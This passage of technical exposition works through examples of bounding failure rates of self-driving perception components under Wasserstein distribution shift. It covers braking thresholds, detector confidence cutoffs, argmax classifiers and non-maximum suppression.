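Suppose the car brakes whenever the estimate is below 15 m, and the recorded estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 m. The car then brakes in 15% of frames. With a W_1 radius of 0.3 m around the estimates, a shift can raise every estimate between 7.3 m and 15 m to the threshold, so that the car brakes in only 7.3% of frames. With a radius of 2 m, the car may never brake, because raising every estimate below 15 m to the threshold takes a shift of only 1.125 m, averaged over all frames.

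Some of those lost braking decisions may be correct, if the cars ahead really are further away. To count only the wrong ones, the engineer can define the failure by the error of the module before the threshold. Failing to brake for a car less than 10 m away requires an estimate of at least 15 m, which is an error of more than 5 m. The ball around the errors then bounds the probability of this failure by 0.1% + (0.3 − 0.002)/5 ≈ 6.1%, and the calculation no longer involves the jump.

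An object detector gives each candidate box a confidence score and discards boxes that score below a threshold, say 0.5. Suppose the car ahead scores 0.9 in 99% of the recorded frames and 0.55 in the rest, and take a W_1 ball of radius 0.01 around this score distribution. Lowering the weakest 1% of scores to 0.5 uses 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 of the radius. The remaining 0.0095 can lower another 0.0095/0.4 ≈ 2.4% of scores from 0.9 to 0.5, so the detector may miss the car in up to 3.4% of frames.

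If the planner treats a missed car as a clear road of 100 m, each miss can change its input by up to 100 m, and the misses add up to 3.4 m to the W_1 radius. The theorem of Figueiredo and colleagues that weights slope bounds by probability leads to nearly the same number. Their condition allows a fixed change β on top of a slope, so it covers bounded jumps. For a module whose outputs are at most J apart, give recorded points at least r from the threshold a slope bound of J/r, and give the nearer points β = J. The new W_1 radius is then

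J · (R/r + share of points closer than r),

which is J times the margin inequality, or 3.5 m here with r = 0.4.

**Argmax.** If a classifier returns the class with the highest score and that class leads by m, the scores must move by at least m/√2 in the L2 norm to change the answer. Suppose the lead is 4 in 95% of frames and 0.5 in the rest, and the W_1 ball around the score distribution has radius 0.1. Changing the answer in all the close frames uses 0.018 of the radius. The remaining 0.082 is enough to change the answer in another 2.9% of frames, so at most 7.9% of answers change.

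**Non-maximum suppression** removes the extra boxes that detectors often return for one object. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats with the remaining boxes. The result depends on which of two overlapping boxes scores higher and whether an overlap exceeds the limit. If none of these comparisons changes, the same boxes are kept. For each recorded frame, the engineer can compute how far the scores and coordinates would have to move to change the nearest comparison, and use that as the frame's distance in the greedy calculation.

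Many of these changes are harmless. Two boxes around the same car might score 0.90 and 0.89, so a tiny shift reverses their order, but the computed distance might change only from 30.0 m to 30.4 m. The engineer should count 0.4 m for such frames instead of the full range.

The most serious error is when the step deletes a second car. Two boxes of equal size, 100 pixels wide and side by side, have an overlap (shared area divided by total area) of 0.45 when they are 37.9 pixels apart. At 33.3 pixels apart the overlap reaches 0.5, a common limit, and the step deletes one of them. A relative shift of 4.6 pixels is therefore enough to delete a car, and for distant cars 10 pixels wide, about half a pixel is enough. The frames that matter most have dense, distant traffic. The centre distribution must contain them in realistic proportions, because the bound includes only the mass near a boundary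 in the recordings.

After a discrete decision, the share of changed decisions can replace the Wasserstein radius. This share bounds the total variation between the old and new decisions, and no later module can increase total variation. If a later module acts only on whether the detector found a car, the probability of any downstream event changes by at most the same 3.4 percentage points. If a planner also receives the estimated distance, the distance still requires a Wasserstein ball.
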